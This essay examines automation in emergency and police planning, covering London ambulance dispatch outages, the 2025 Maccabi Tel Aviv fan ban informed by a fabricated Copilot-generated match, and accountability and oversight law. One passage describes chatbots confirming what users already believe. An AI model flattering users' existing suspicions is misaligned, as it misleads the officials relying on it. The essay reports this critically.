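Shortly after 2 a.m. on 4 November, the computers froze. About three weeks earlier, a programmer had accidentally left in some code that used a little memory every time the system sent an ambulance, and the memory had run out. The backup server did not take over, because the supplier had set it up only for the fully paperless system. Staff listened to recordings of the calls to make sure they had not missed any, then switched entirely to paper, telephone and radio, with little disruption.

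The staff had used manual methods very recently and the failure came at a quiet time of night, advantages that a control room today might lack. Their success shows that staff can take over from a failed system at short notice, but not that they could still do so after years without practice.

The inquiry still supported computerised dispatch but wanted the service to introduce it more gradually. Allocators would first receive reliable information on vehicles and make their own choices. Later the software could suggest ambulances to them, and call-takers would send vehicles directly only when everyone fully trusted those suggestions. The chief executive had resigned before the inquiry reported, and the chairman of the board stepped down after it did.

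### What the inquiry said about deaths

The inquiry did not endorse claims linking the October breakdown to patients' deaths. News reports had said that the breakdown might have led to 20 deaths, and a trade union had said that the computer had "directly led to patients dying". The inquiry said that only a coroner could determine whether a late ambulance had caused a death. Coroners had considered 26 cases since November 1991, and none had concluded that the service was to blame.

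The inquiry left open the possibility that the delays had caused deaths. It accepted that the service had often responded too slowly, and wrote that even one death caused by a delay would be "one too many". Bottomley went further than this evidence allowed when she called the claims of lost lives "irresponsible scaremongering". In the same debate, an MP from her own party said that three of his constituents had died after waiting far too long for an ambulance, and that one man's wife had waited eight minutes for someone to answer her 999 call. It is often hard to prove that a patient would have lived if help had come sooner, so the lack of a coroner's ruling is weak evidence that the delays were harmless.

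### New Year's Day 2017

By 2017 the London Ambulance Service depended on computerised dispatch but trained its staff to work without it. According to its *Report on the New Year’s Day 2017 Computer Aided Dispatch system outage* (2017), the system failed at half past midnight on New Year's Day. As in November 1992, a small fault had built up unnoticed. A software upgrade 18 months earlier had stopped a database from emptying its recycle bin properly, and on a very busy night managing the bin took up all the system's capacity.

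Staff switched to paper forms and a card index of the software's questions for judging urgency. They had practised this regularly, but it was much slower than using the computer. The service regularly receives more than 2,500 calls between midnight and 6 a.m. on New Year's Day, compared with 700 to 800 on a typical night. The paper system could not keep up, and neighbouring ambulance services were too busy to help much, so other agencies answered 494 of the calls. The computer was running again within 90 minutes, but full recovery took another four hours because staff had to enter the paper records while calls kept coming in.

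A second period on paper that spring helps show whether the problem on New Year's Day was a lack of skill or a lack of capacity. On the night of 26 April, the service switched the system off to install updates. The updates failed, and staff stayed on paper until 1.30 the following afternoon. The service measured no delays in answering calls or sending ambulances. This suggests that staff knew how to dispatch on paper, and that on New Year's Day there was too much work for such a slow method. But the April shutdown was planned, so staff could prepare for it. The service also reported on its own performance, though two national health bodies vetted the report.

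One patient who died on New Year's Day may have waited longer because of the number of calls and the switch to paper. The patient was conscious and breathing when the call came in, and the call handler gave the case the second-highest priority. No ambulance was free, so the handler stayed on the line. When the patient suddenly got worse, the handler raised the priority, and an ambulance arrived in 12 minutes, too late to save the patient. The handler seems to have judged the case properly without the computer. The service would not comment on whether the delay had affected the outcome, because a coroner had yet to hold an inquest. The service found no other significant harm to patients.

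The reviews that followed produced 55 recommendations, many of them about manual fallback. They called for:

- regular refresher training for control-room staff and also for ambulance crews, because dispatchers working on paper rely on what crews tell them
- cards reminding staff which details they must write down
- supervisors who check the forms during an outage, while there is still time to correct them
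- planned shutdowns as part of preparing for events such as New Year's Eve and the Notting Hill Carnival
- research into backup software, which might spare staff from using paper at all.

The amount of practice these measures would provide is harder to judge. One recommendation was to average at least two and a half maintenance shutdowns a year, so that each of the control room's five shifts would experience one every two years. Bainbridge advised far more frequent practice. The service also planned a paper exercise for every shift in 2017, but an exercise on an ordinary night would not prepare staff for three times the usual number of calls.

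Neither London report shows whether dispatchers who learned the job on a computer do worse on paper than those who learned it by hand, because the investigators examined the control room as a whole, not individual dispatchers. The service could have compared the two groups during its planned shutdowns by recording when each dispatcher had joined and how many mistakes they made on their forms.

### The ban on Maccabi Tel Aviv fans

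Unlike the dispatchers in London, who knew when the software had failed, the planners in Birmingham didn't notice that their information was false. On 6 November 2025, Aston Villa played the Israeli club Maccabi Tel Aviv at home, with no away fans in the ground. Shabana Mahmood, the home secretary, told Parliament that Birmingham City Council had decided to exclude away fans on the advice of its safety advisory group, which had acted on a recommendation from West Midlands Police (Hansard, 2026). Such groups bring together councils, emergency services and other bodies to advise on the safety of events.

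The order of events is important, because the best-known AI error appeared in writing only after the group had given its advice.

| Date | What happened |
|---|---|
| 1 October 2025 | An officer speaks to Dutch police by video about disorder around Maccabi's match against Ajax in Amsterdam in November 2024 |
| 7 October | The silver commander briefs the advisory group in person |
| 8 October | The gold commander recommends that the group review whether away fans should attend |
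| 10 October | The gold commander sends the group a letter containing false claims about Amsterdam |
| 16 October | After another spoken briefing, the group confirms its advice to give away fans no tickets |
| 24 October | The group considers the matter afresh, using a written police report that mentions an invented match against West Ham |
| 6 November | The match takes place without away fans |

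The force at first planned to let the fans come. It changed its position after the call with the Dutch police and after reading official Dutch reports, according to *Inspection of police forces' contributions to safety advisory groups* (Cooke, 2026). Cooke, then the chief inspector of constabulary, could not establish what the Dutch police had said on the call. Nobody recorded it, and the West Midlands officer threw away his handwritten notes after turning them into an email.

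Cooke listed eight inaccuracies in the report of 24 October. The first was that Maccabi had played West Ham in November 2023, a match that never took place. An interviewee told inspectors that this claim came from a search with Microsoft's Copilot assistant.

The other seven concerned Amsterdam. The report stated that 5,000 Dutch officers had policed the match, but Dutch commanders told inspectors they had deployed 1,200. It stated that Maccabi fans had thrown "innocent members of the public into the river", when it was a Maccabi fan who had been thrown into a canal. It referred to "several" injured officers, but only one was injured, with hearing loss. It described serious assaults on Muslim drivers, although only one assault on a taxi driver was recorded, and exaggerated how many Palestinian flags the fans had torn down. It claimed that the fans had targeted Muslim communities, when they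 had targeted individuals, and presented as fact an unsupported figure for the number of fans with links to the Israeli military.

### Whether AI affected the decision

The invented match does not explain the ban, because it appeared in the report eight days after the group had confirmed its advice. Cooke also found that the spoken briefing on 16 October did not contain the false claims in the police's written documents.

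Other material from AI did reach the group earlier. The Home Affairs Committee's *Maccabi Tel Aviv fan ban* (2026), a parliamentary inquiry report, found that some of the force's key claims about Amsterdam came from a Copilot query. Some of the questionable information in the letter of 10 October also came from an AI search. Cooke noted that the commanders would have had the inaccuracies in mind when they decided what to recommend, even though the briefing on 16 October left them out. AI may therefore have strengthened their case, but nobody has shown that they would have recommended anything different without it.

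The commanders had other reasons for concern. The force had intelligence from early September that people in some local communities were being urged to "arm themselves" before the match, and it expected large protests. A sounder assessment might have led to the same decision. The Home Affairs Committee still considered the ban proportionate to the risk, according to *The Prohibition of Maccabi Tel Aviv Supporters* (2026), but that report criticises the ban and argues that ordinary policing would probably have been enough.

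### Why nobody caught the errors

Cooke concluded that confirmation bias had influenced the force's assessment, and the Home Affairs Committee agreed. The errors support this view, because all seven about Amsterdam made the disorder, or the Maccabi fans' part in it, seem worse than it was. If carelessness were the only cause, some errors should have made the disorder or the fans' part in it seem less serious. However, Cooke listed only some of the inaccuracies, and newspapers had already drawn attention to exaggerated claims, so the list may not be representative.

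The force had also consulted too few people who might have contradicted it. It spoke to Dutch police but apparently not to forces elsewhere that had policed Maccabi's matches more recently. It consulted Birmingham's Jewish community only after recommending the ban. Cooke found no evidence that antisemitism played any part in the recommendation.

Confirmation bias explains the invented match less well. A previous match in London is not evidence that a team's fans are violent, so someone could accept that it had happened without already thinking the fans were violent. Someone seems to have treated Copilot's answer as fact without looking it up, which is automation bias if they would have checked the same claim from a colleague, and ordinary carelessness if they would not. The escape-route experiment with Dutch police could separate the influence of officers' beliefs from that of the computer's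 advice because the researchers varied the advice, whereas an inquiry has only one set of events to examine.

The case also does not show that police had lost the skill to check intelligence. Anyone could have discovered the false match by looking at a list of past fixtures. Official Dutch reports contradicted or failed to support at least four of the other claims, and Cooke understood that the force had assessed such reports when planning for the match. West Midlands also had a dedicated structure for checking intelligence, but some of the material in the written report never passed through it. The intelligence bronze commander did not help prepare the report. The force therefore had people who could have caught the errors but did not use them. The silver commander wrote the report, and the most senior level of the force approved it without correcting it.

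The advisory group did no better, although its chair had asked for information that was "robust and capable of carrying the weight" that members might place on it. The Home Affairs Committee criticised the group for accepting the recommendation on so little evidence that it had to ask for more afterwards, and pointed out that the events in Amsterdam were a matter of public record. But members depended on the police for intelligence, and Cooke thought the force had argued so strongly for a ban that they had little or no choice.

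### The chief constable's denials

Craig Guildford, the chief constable, twice gave Parliament a wrong explanation for the West Ham error. On 1 December 2025 he attributed it to "social media scraping" and denied that anyone had used an AI search. On 6 January 2026 he told the Home Affairs Committee that the force did not use AI and that the match had come from a Google search. He had told inspectors that the force did not use AI to prepare the report. Another interviewee contradicted him and called the error "an AI hallucination", a common term for false AI output that appears factual.

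Guildford wrote to the Committee on 12 January to correct his evidence and apologise, saying he had believed it was true. The Committee accepted that he had not misled it intentionally, because nobody had told him about Copilot before he gave evidence. But others in the force knew about it by 6 January, and the Committee criticised his "remarkable lack of professional curiosity". It had also seen evidence that the use of Copilot was unauthorised.

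Guildford vouched for information without knowing where it came from, like the Dutch police managers who did not know that their intelligence staff had stopped using the crime forecasts. Readers of the finished report could not tell which sentences came from Copilot, which came from the Dutch police and which were assumptions. Guildford later admitted that the figure of 5,000 officers was a "professional assumption". Cooke found poor record-keeping throughout the planning, including notes that officers wrote long after the events. Better notes would have made Copilot's errors easier to trace, though they might not have stopped anyone from using it.

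Guildford stepped down in January 2026 and received £57,800, according to the Coventry Observer's *Ex-West Midlands Police Chief Handed £57,800 on Departure* (2026). The same month, the Independent Office for Police Conduct (IOPC) began an investigation. In August, the IOPC (2026) announced that it was investigating Guildford, another senior officer and a member of staff for possible gross misconduct, and two more senior officers for possible misconduct.

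The staff member allegedly took inaccurate information from AI searches and did nothing to keep it out of briefings. One senior officer allegedly failed to ensure that the written report was accurate, and Guildford may have failed to ensure that it was scrutinised enough. The IOPC had not found against any of them, and stressed that its notices would not necessarily lead to disciplinary proceedings. Its announcement said that the briefing of 24 October had "underpinned" the ban. That briefing may have helped to keep the ban in place, but it cannot have been the basis for the group's original advice on 16 October.

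### The inspectorate's recommendations

According to Hammond's *HMICFRS demands review into public safety at events over ‘insufficient’ frameworks* (2026), the inspectorate published its final report on 4 September 2026. The report called for a government review of public safety at events and made 36 other recommendations, according to Police Professional's *Government must review public safety at events, says inspectorate* (2026).

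Several of the inspectorate's recommendations concern AI. It wants the College of Policing to update its intelligence guidance to cover AI, and chief constables to introduce robust checks on any intelligence or risk assessment that staff produce with AI. Under separate guidance due by the end of 2026, event organisers and members of advisory groups should declare when they have used AI, and a person should always verify the AI's output. West Midlands Police has reported that it no longer allows AI in similar intelligence work.

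These measures would help only if staff admit to using AI, and in West Midlands the chief constable did not find out for weeks that it had been used. Checking only AI-assisted work could also miss human errors. The figure of 5,000 officers, for example, may have come from a misunderstanding, since Dutch commanders said they had mentioned that number about a different match, in Paris. Requiring someone to trace every important claim to its original source would address both kinds of error, and would not depend on staff disclosing a Copilot search. It would take longer, but the force had 30 days between the first advisory group meeting and the match.

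### How common such failures are

Inquiries are good at establishing how a failure happened because investigators can compare accounts with records. Cooke's team examined about 200 documents, held 20 interviews and watched recordings of police and advisory group meetings. In London, the 1992 inquiry could trace how one missing update on an ambulance's position led to a longer wait for a patient. Such evidence is enough to show that a particular chain of events can happen.

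An inquiry into a planning failure does not show how often such failures happen, because governments order inquiries into failures and not into ordinary working days. One force's AI error could become a national scandal whether British police had used AI in a hundred briefings that year or a hundred thousand. Calculating an error rate would require knowing that total, as well as how many other errors colleagues caught or nobody noticed. Errors are also more likely to come to light in well-publicised cases. A false fixture in the plan for an obscure match would probably have gone unnoticed, since no newspaper would have had a reason to check it.

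London's ambulance service provides a rare record of failures that did not make the news. It had ten unplanned outages between December 2013 and November 2016, and NHS England found no reported impact or significant concern from eight of them. Anyone who knew only about the failures of October 1992 and New Year's Day 2017 would greatly overestimate how often an outage overwhelms a control room. The eight outages with no reported impact may still have caused harm, because a dispatcher working on paper may never learn that a patient waited too long.

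Inquiries also overlook much of the skill that prevents failures. London's allocators had corrected the software's mistakes for months before October 1992, but the inquiry described this work only because it was investigating why the system later broke down. If managers had kept the paper records, the allocators might have gone on correcting the software without anyone studying how often they needed to.

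Researchers could estimate how often AI errors reach police plans by tracing each factual claim in a random sample of briefings to its source. Surveying forces would be cheaper but less reliable. For example, a survey of chief constables in early January 2026 would have wrongly counted West Midlands as a force that did not use AI.

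## Who answers for a plan made with a machine

When a plan fails, somebody should have to answer for it. Bovens, in *Analysing and Assessing Accountability*, defines accountability as a relationship in which an actor has to explain and justify their conduct to a forum, the forum can ask questions and pass judgement, and the actor may face consequences. Bovens notes elsewhere that the actor can be an individual or an agency. In planning, the actor might be a dispatcher, a silver commander or a whole police force, and the forum might be a coroner, an inspectorate or a parliamentary committee.

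### How changes in skill weaken accountability

It is harder to identify who should answer for a plan when the skill of making it has moved to other people. A sergeant who signs a patrol plan based on a forecast may have decided very little, and the data scientist who set the threshold for a hot spot may never have heard of the street. At the Dutch station where intelligence officers replaced the forecasts with their own choices, the managers did not know this was happening, so anyone who questioned them would not have found out.

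The person who acts on a plan then has to give reasons for it. A planner who can no longer plan unaided can report that the software recommended a route, but not why that route was better than the alternatives. Experienced planners, like the fire officer in the burning house, can't always give reasons either. A list of the factors behind a software forecast may explain a patrol better than a sergeant who relies on instinct can. Whether automation makes explanations worse therefore depends on the planner and the tool.

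The people who review a failed plan also need planning skill. Senior officers and inspectors often learned to judge plans by making them. If future commanders have only ever approved a computer's plans, fewer reviewers will know what a competent planner would have noticed. They may instead ask whether the planner followed the software, which would make following it the safest choice for a planner's career. Snellman's weather forecasters and some wildfire managers already felt this pressure.

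Penalising someone for a bad plan improves future plans only if that person could have done better. Threatening to dismiss a dispatcher will not teach them to allocate ambulances by hand. If the skill now belongs to a contractor, like the risk analysts who valued the sites in Boston's port, a police disciplinary panel may have no power over the people whose judgement mattered most. Accountability need not weaken when skills move to other people, but the body reviewing the plan must be able to question whoever has those skills now.

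### Blame that falls on the nearest person

Elish (2019), in *Moral Crumple Zones*, describes how a person can take the blame for a system's failure despite having had limited control over what it did. Elish calls this person a moral crumple zone because taking the blame protects the technology's reputation, much as a car's crumple zone protects the driver by absorbing the force of a crash. Elish developed the idea from several well-known accidents and the press coverage that followed them.

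*Moral crumple zones*, a column in the Observer newspaper, cites the operators of the Three Mile Island nuclear plant, the pilots of an Air France jet and the safety driver in a self-driving Uber car as examples of people in this position. The Air France crash in 2009 began when ice blocked the aircraft's speed sensors and the autopilot switched off. The crew suddenly had to fly by hand at high altitude, and stalled the aircraft.

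A dispatcher could end up in the same position. Suppose software overlooks the closest ambulance and recommends another, the dispatcher approves it within five seconds, and the patient dies. The log contains the dispatcher's name and the time of approval. It probably doesn't include the manager who halved the staff, or the years in which the dispatcher never had to find an ambulance on a map.

But a person with limited control still has some control. American investigators found that the Uber driver had been looking at a phone before the car killed a pedestrian. A forum could test whether blame is fair by giving a dozen other dispatchers the same case, with the same screen and the same five seconds. If most of them also approved the wrong ambulance, punishing one dispatcher would do little to prevent the next mistake.

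Elish's cases are famous accidents, so they cannot show how often operators take the blame for a system's failure. Senior leaders can also take the blame, as in the West Midlands, where the chief constable left his post.

### Distance from the harm

Unlike Elish, who examines how other people assign blame, Cummings (2006) examines how responsible the user feels in *Automation and Accountability in Decision Support System Interface Design*. Cummings argues that a computer interface can act as a "moral buffer", putting psychological distance between people and the harm they may cause. Most of the examples are military, such as missiles that people can redirect in flight from more than 1,000 miles away.

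Cummings draws on Stanley Milgram's experiments of the 1960s, in which a researcher told participants to give someone what they believed were increasingly strong electric shocks. When the victim was in another room, 35% of participants refused to go on, compared with 70% when the victim was beside them. Cummings also cites research showing that people feel less responsible for a task when they share it, and suggests that users may come to treat the computer as one more member of the group. Cummings therefore proposes involving as few people as possible in each decision. Skitka's finding that a second person did not reduce errors is consistent with that proposal.

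This argument relies on an analogy, since Milgram's participants were obeying a person rather than a machine. Cummings acknowledges that researchers know little about how working through a computer affects moral responsibility. A commander with a paper map cannot see the residents either, but a computer might add to the distance by replacing a frightened caller's voice with a line in a ranked list. Cummings also accepts that police and medical staff need some distance to do their jobs. A dispatcher who has to send a crew past one critically ill patient to reach another could hardly work without it.

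### The people who build the systems

Designers are even further removed from street policing. For *Understanding Data Professionals in the Police* (2023), Fest, Schäfer and colleagues interviewed 21 people who build or work with algorithms for the Dutch police. Most had spent less than two years in the job and had little or no experience of operational police work. They had a lot of freedom, partly because managers often couldn't say what they wanted from a system. One interviewee described thinking up several interpretations of a request and taking them to the managers, who generally agreed because they had no better idea.

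The researchers focused on when a system is good enough to test in practice or put into use, which all these employees have to decide at some point. Most of those asked said user satisfaction mattered most. This standard is risky if police officers prefer advice that matches their intuition, as the Dutch experiment on escape routes found, because a tool could then meet it by confirming what officers already believe.

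The data professionals also ran numerical tests, but most conceded they had no agreed target to compare the results with. One had built a dashboard that turned green when a system was accurate enough to launch. When asked how his team had chosen the threshold, he said "those are the kind of things data scientists just kinda make up".

The interviewees knew about public values such as privacy and fairness, and many had joined the police to do something useful for society. But Fest and colleagues found that they played down their own responsibility in four ways:

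- About half felt far removed from citizens, for example because they did not handle data about individuals.
- 85% pointed out that others shared the responsibility, such as managers, colleagues who reviewed the code and the people who would use the system.
- Twelve of the 21 felt less responsible for mistakes while a system was still experimental, as long as they had told users so.
- Some put off questions about values because the system was far from finished or time was short.

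One of them said that "no one gets shot because I put something at the top of a list". He then corrected himself, because the software determines what officers see and therefore what they pursue.

Some of these arguments are reasonable. Responsibility in a police force is shared, and Fest and colleagues regard the distancing as a symptom of a new and poorly defined job rather than a personal failing. They did not examine whether any of the systems had caused harm. But the second argument is dangerous when combined with automation bias, because the designers expect users to catch the software's mistakes, while users may assume the designers have already done so.

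Written rules had little effect on this. Twenty of the 21 knew of European guidelines and the police's own quality framework for big data, but did not use them regularly. None recalled checking their interpretation of the rules with a privacy or legal expert before building it into a system. *Paper vs. practice*, an earlier study by Fest and two other researchers, also found a wide gap between governance rules and everyday work in Dutch municipalities and the police.

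### Naming a responsible person

A common remedy is to make one identifiable person answer for each decision. *Demand Limits on Police AI*, by the British human rights group Liberty, calls for "a named, accountable human" behind every decision that police make with AI. Naming someone identifies who is responsible but does not give that person the knowledge, time or authority to make a good decision. Liberty also wants training, independent testing, a traceable record of each decision and a regulator.

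The American army's Patriot missile system had human supervisors during the Iraq war. According to Cummings, they had ten seconds to veto the computer's decision, their displays were confusing and often wrong, and they lacked training. The system shot down a British and an American aircraft, killing three airmen. A rule that required a named supervisor would have made it easier to find someone to blame, but it would not have given the supervisors more time, better displays or more training.

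More time may not be enough for people reviewing a language model's work. Relins and Birks argue that a person reviewing a score can add something the machine lacks, such as knowledge of a closed road, without repeating its calculation. But when a language model writes a threat assessment, it does the analyst's own work. To find its errors, the reviewer must already know the right analysis or work it out independently, which cancels the time saved by using the model.

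A reviewer can catch some errors without redoing the whole assessment, for example by checking whether a football match took place. But omissions are a serious problem, because someone who reads only the model's summary cannot tell that it left out a crucial report. To catch them, the reviewer needs the skill to produce an assessment unaided, and routine use of the model may weaken that skill.

### When accountability makes people check

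A named person might still take more care because they expect questions. Skitka, Mosier and Burdick tested this idea in *Accountability and Automation Bias* (2000), using another flight simulation with students. They told some students they would have to justify their performance, and varied what each had to answer for. Students accountable for accurate decisions or for their overall performance made fewer errors of omission and commission. Being accountable only for response speed or the tracking task did not have the same benefit.

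This distinction matters in a control room, where managers often judge staff by response times. A dispatcher who has to explain only slow decisions has a reason to approve the computer's choice quickly. The experiment suggests that managers should also take a sample of ordinary decisions, including fast ones, and ask whether the dispatcher checked the computer's choice.

The result may apply less well to experienced staff. In *Automation Bias*, Mosier, Skitka and colleagues found that holding professional pilots accountable made no significant difference to their performance. Pilots who said they felt accountable for how they used the automation checked it more and made fewer errors. But the researchers found this pattern only afterwards, and careful pilots may be more likely to feel accountable.

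The audience a planner answers to also matters. In *Accounting for the Effects of Accountability* (1999), a review of earlier research, Lerner and Tetlock concluded that people think most self-critically when they learn, before forming an opinion, that they will have to explain themselves to a well-informed audience whose views they do not know, and which cares about accuracy and how they reached the decision. A sergeant who knows that the chief constable has just spent millions on a forecasting system can guess the chief's views, and the easiest way to satisfy the chief is to follow the forecast.

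Accountability encourages people to use the skill they have but doesn't restore skill they have lost, so it should reduce automation bias more than it reduces deskilling. *AI Safety and Automation Bias*, from the Georgetown University research centre CSET, traces automation bias to users, technical design and organisations. Putting one user's name on a decision addresses only the first of these causes.

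### Green's case against oversight rules

Ben Green goes further in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), arguing that requiring human oversight can do harm. Green examined 41 policies from around the world. Some banned fully automated decisions, some required that staff be free to overrule an algorithm, and others required "meaningful" oversight, for instance through explanations or training.

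Green argues that most of the policies rely on people to spot and correct an algorithm's mistakes, which experiments suggest they often cannot do. In Green's view, such policies give false reassurance, because an agency can adopt a flawed or controversial tool on the grounds that a person has the final word. They also shift responsibility from the officials and companies that chose the tool to the front-line worker who uses it, making that worker what Elish calls a "moral crumple zone".

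The best reply is that some people do catch mistakes. De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova, in *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (2020), studied an American child-welfare hotline where a technical fault had produced some wrong risk scores. Staff followed the wrong scores less often than the correct ones, even though overruling a score could require a supervisor's approval. London's ambulance allocators corrected the errors of faulty dispatch software for months before October 1992. Abolishing human oversight in either place would have removed a working safeguard. A legal duty of oversight also gives courts something to enforce, and ineffective oversight may be easier to strengthen than to replace.

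However, the staff in both examples had information that did not come from the software, and London's allocators had long experience of doing the work without it. Without those conditions, much of the reply to Green no longer holds. Oversight that works in the first year may fail in the fifteenth, when the people who learned the job without the software have retired, even if the rule and the job title stay the same.

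Green would require an agency to show that an algorithm suits the task and to provide evidence that its staff can oversee it as planned. The public or its representatives would then review the case before the agency could use the tool. A police force could gather part of this evidence by planting errors in a trial of the software and counting how many its planners found. It would need to repeat the trial every few years, because the first users' results are weak evidence of their successors' skills.

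### Vagle on ignorance as an excuse

In *AI Agnotology, Cognitive Surrender, and Policing Accountability*, Vagle (2026) worries that nobody will take the blame when an AI tool gives police a wrong answer. "Agnotology" is the study of how people and institutions deliberately produce ignorance. Vagle argues that AI tools keep police ignorant in two ways. Officers can't see how the tool reached its answer, and they have less reason to look for other information because the tool presents one answer as the best. If that answer is wrong, the force can blame the tool, making it an "accountability sink".

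The main example involves an arrest rather than a plan. In July 2025 police arrested Angela Lipps at her home in Tennessee for bank fraud in North Dakota, a state she had never visited. Facial recognition software had linked her to the crime. She spent more than five months in jail before a judge dismissed the charges. The software's manufacturer said trained officers had to corroborate a match independently, and the police acknowledged "a few errors", including their reliance on a partner agency's use of AI.

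Police could have prevented this arrest without understanding how the software worked. Lipps had proof that she was in Tennessee when the fraud took place, and an ordinary investigation could have found it. Vagle stresses the software's hidden workings, but the case is better evidence that police skipped a check they knew how to make. Vagle also suggests that using AI in good faith can shield a police department from liability, but cites no court ruling that excused one for this reason.

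Vagle also warns that chatbots tend to confirm what their users already believe, which applies more directly to planning. A commander who asks one about a group of supporters he already distrusts may get an answer that repeats his suspicion but looks like an independent assessment. Confirmation bias would shape how he asks the question, and automation bias would then make him less likely to doubt the answer.

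Elish expects the operator to take too much of the blame and Vagle expects the machine to take it, but both can happen in the same case. An organisation may blame the software in public and the dispatcher in a disciplinary hearing, while nobody questions the managers who bought the system and decided how many people would supervise it.

### What the law requires

A law could require services to test whether planners can do their work, or only require a person to be involved. Many rules on automated decisions protect the individual a decision concerns, so they may not cover a patrol plan, which usually concerns a whole neighbourhood.

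| Rule | Does it require a test of planners' competence? | Does it cover plans that are not about one person? |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | No, but people who oversee high-risk systems need competence, training and authority | Yes for emergency dispatch, generally no for place-based patrol forecasts |
| UK Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 | No, it refers only to "meaningful human involvement" | No |
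| UK Equality Act 2010 | No, but police may have to investigate whether software is biased | Yes |
| UK civil contingencies regulations | Partly, through training and exercises | Yes, for emergency plans |
| California's law on AI in police reports | No, an officer has to review and sign the report | No |
| US federal memorandum on AI | Partly, but it leaves the form of assessment open | Yes, but only for federal agencies |

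### The European Union

The EU's AI Act, passed in 2024, applies its main requirements to uses it lists as high-risk. These include software that evaluates and classifies emergency calls, and software that dispatches police, fire or medical crews or sets their priority. Article 14 requires the makers of high-risk systems to design them so that people can oversee them effectively. Under the article, the overseer must be able to understand the system's limits, interpret its output, overrule it and stop it, and should also remain aware of automation bias.

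Article 26 requires organisations that use these systems, such as ambulance services, to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority, and to support them. It does not specify how to measure competence, and it does not require anyone to test dispatchers with the software switched off. A service could therefore train every dispatcher to use the software and still have nobody who could work without it.

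Place-based patrol forecasts are mostly outside these rules. The police uses on the list concern individuals, such as assessing a person's risk of offending or becoming a victim. The Act also bans predicting that someone will commit a crime solely from profiling or personality traits, but under the European Commission's guidelines of February 2025, forecasts about places generally fall outside the ban. The discontinued Dutch system would therefore probably have avoided both the ban and the high-risk rules. A forecast that also named likely offenders could be subject to either.

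A listed system can also escape the high-risk rules if it only performs a narrow or preparatory task and does not profile people, which might exempt software that just estimates arrival times. The list does not cover using a general-purpose chatbot to write an assessment of a football crowd. Relins and Birks object to any such division between high and low stakes, because a routine summary can become critical when a supervisor uses it to decide whether someone is in danger. Article 4, in its original wording, requires organisations to ensure that staff have sufficient "AI literacy" whatever the system's level of risk, but staff who understand AI may still be unable to plan.

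The duties for the listed high-risk uses were due to apply from 2 August 2026. In May 2026, negotiators for the European Parliament and the member states agreed to postpone them to 2 December 2027. The original Act also gave public authorities until August 2030 to bring many systems already in use into compliance. A dispatcher could therefore work with such software for years before Article 26 required the employer to consider whether the dispatcher was competent to oversee it.

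### The United Kingdom

In February 2026, the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 changed Britain's rules on automated decisions, including those made by police. A decision counts as fully automated if no person had "meaningful" involvement in it. If such a decision has a serious adverse effect on someone, that person is normally entitled to be told about it, to contest it and to have a human intervene. An organisation judging whether involvement was meaningful must consider how far the decision relied on profiling, but the Act does not require it to consider whether the person involved could have reached a sound decision alone.

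These rights belong to individuals whose data an organisation has processed. A decision to patrol one estate instead of another is not normally about any individual resident, so residents could not use these rights to challenge it. The ban on Maccabi Tel Aviv fans would not have qualified as an automated decision either, because people made it, although some of their information was poor.

Equality law requires public bodies in Britain to consider how their policies affect people of different races, sexes and other protected groups. In 2020 the Court of Appeal ruled that South Wales Police had breached this duty by failing to investigate whether its live facial recognition software was biased. The force had relied partly on the fact that officers checked each match. The judges did not think this was enough and observed that people also make mistakes.

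The same duty applies to patrol planning, so a force that sends officers where software directs them should find out whether the software treats some communities unfairly. But the duty concerns discrimination, so a force could comply with it while using forecasts that are useless in every neighbourhood or that leave planners unable to work without them.

### The United States

The United States has no general equivalent of the EU's AI Act, and its rules often concern a single tool or type of document. A California law that took effect in January 2026 requires police to disclose when they have used AI to write an official report. The officer must sign the report to confirm that they reviewed it and that the facts are true. The force must also keep the first AI-written draft, so a court can see what the officer changed.

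This is the remedy of making a named person responsible, with better records. The signature shows who that person is, and an unchanged draft with an obvious error would be evidence that nobody read it properly. But the law does not require officers to be tested on whether they can write a sound report themselves, and it does not cover patrol plans. Guidance has a similar gap. *Critical Case Studies* (2026), from the Council on Criminal Justice, an American think tank, applies the council's advice to police reports, public defenders' work and the classification of prisoners, but not to operational planning.

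A White House memorandum of April 2025 comes closer to requiring a test. It applies to federal agencies that use AI as a principal basis for decisions with significant effects on rights or safety, including public safety, and not only to decisions about individuals. It could therefore cover AI that helps the Coast Guard schedule patrols or the Forest Service plan for a fire. Agencies must test such systems before using them and ensure that operators are adequately trained and assessed, but each agency decides what to assess. The memorandum does not bind city police or county emergency managers, who do most American patrol and evacuation planning.

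### A rule written for emergencies

In Britain, regulations made in 2005 require police forces, fire and ambulance services and local councils to include training and exercises in their emergency plans. This requirement comes closer than any other British rule to testing planners' skill, though it doesn't mention AI. The exercises are supposed to show whether a plan works, so a service has to do more than name the person in charge.

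The regulations do not require anyone to switch off the software during an exercise. A council could rehearse an evacuation every year with its traffic model running and never learn whether its staff could manage without it. It could find out by turning the model off halfway through, which would need no new law. The results would also give an inspector or coroner something that a signature cannot provide, which is evidence of what the planners were able to do before the emergency began.
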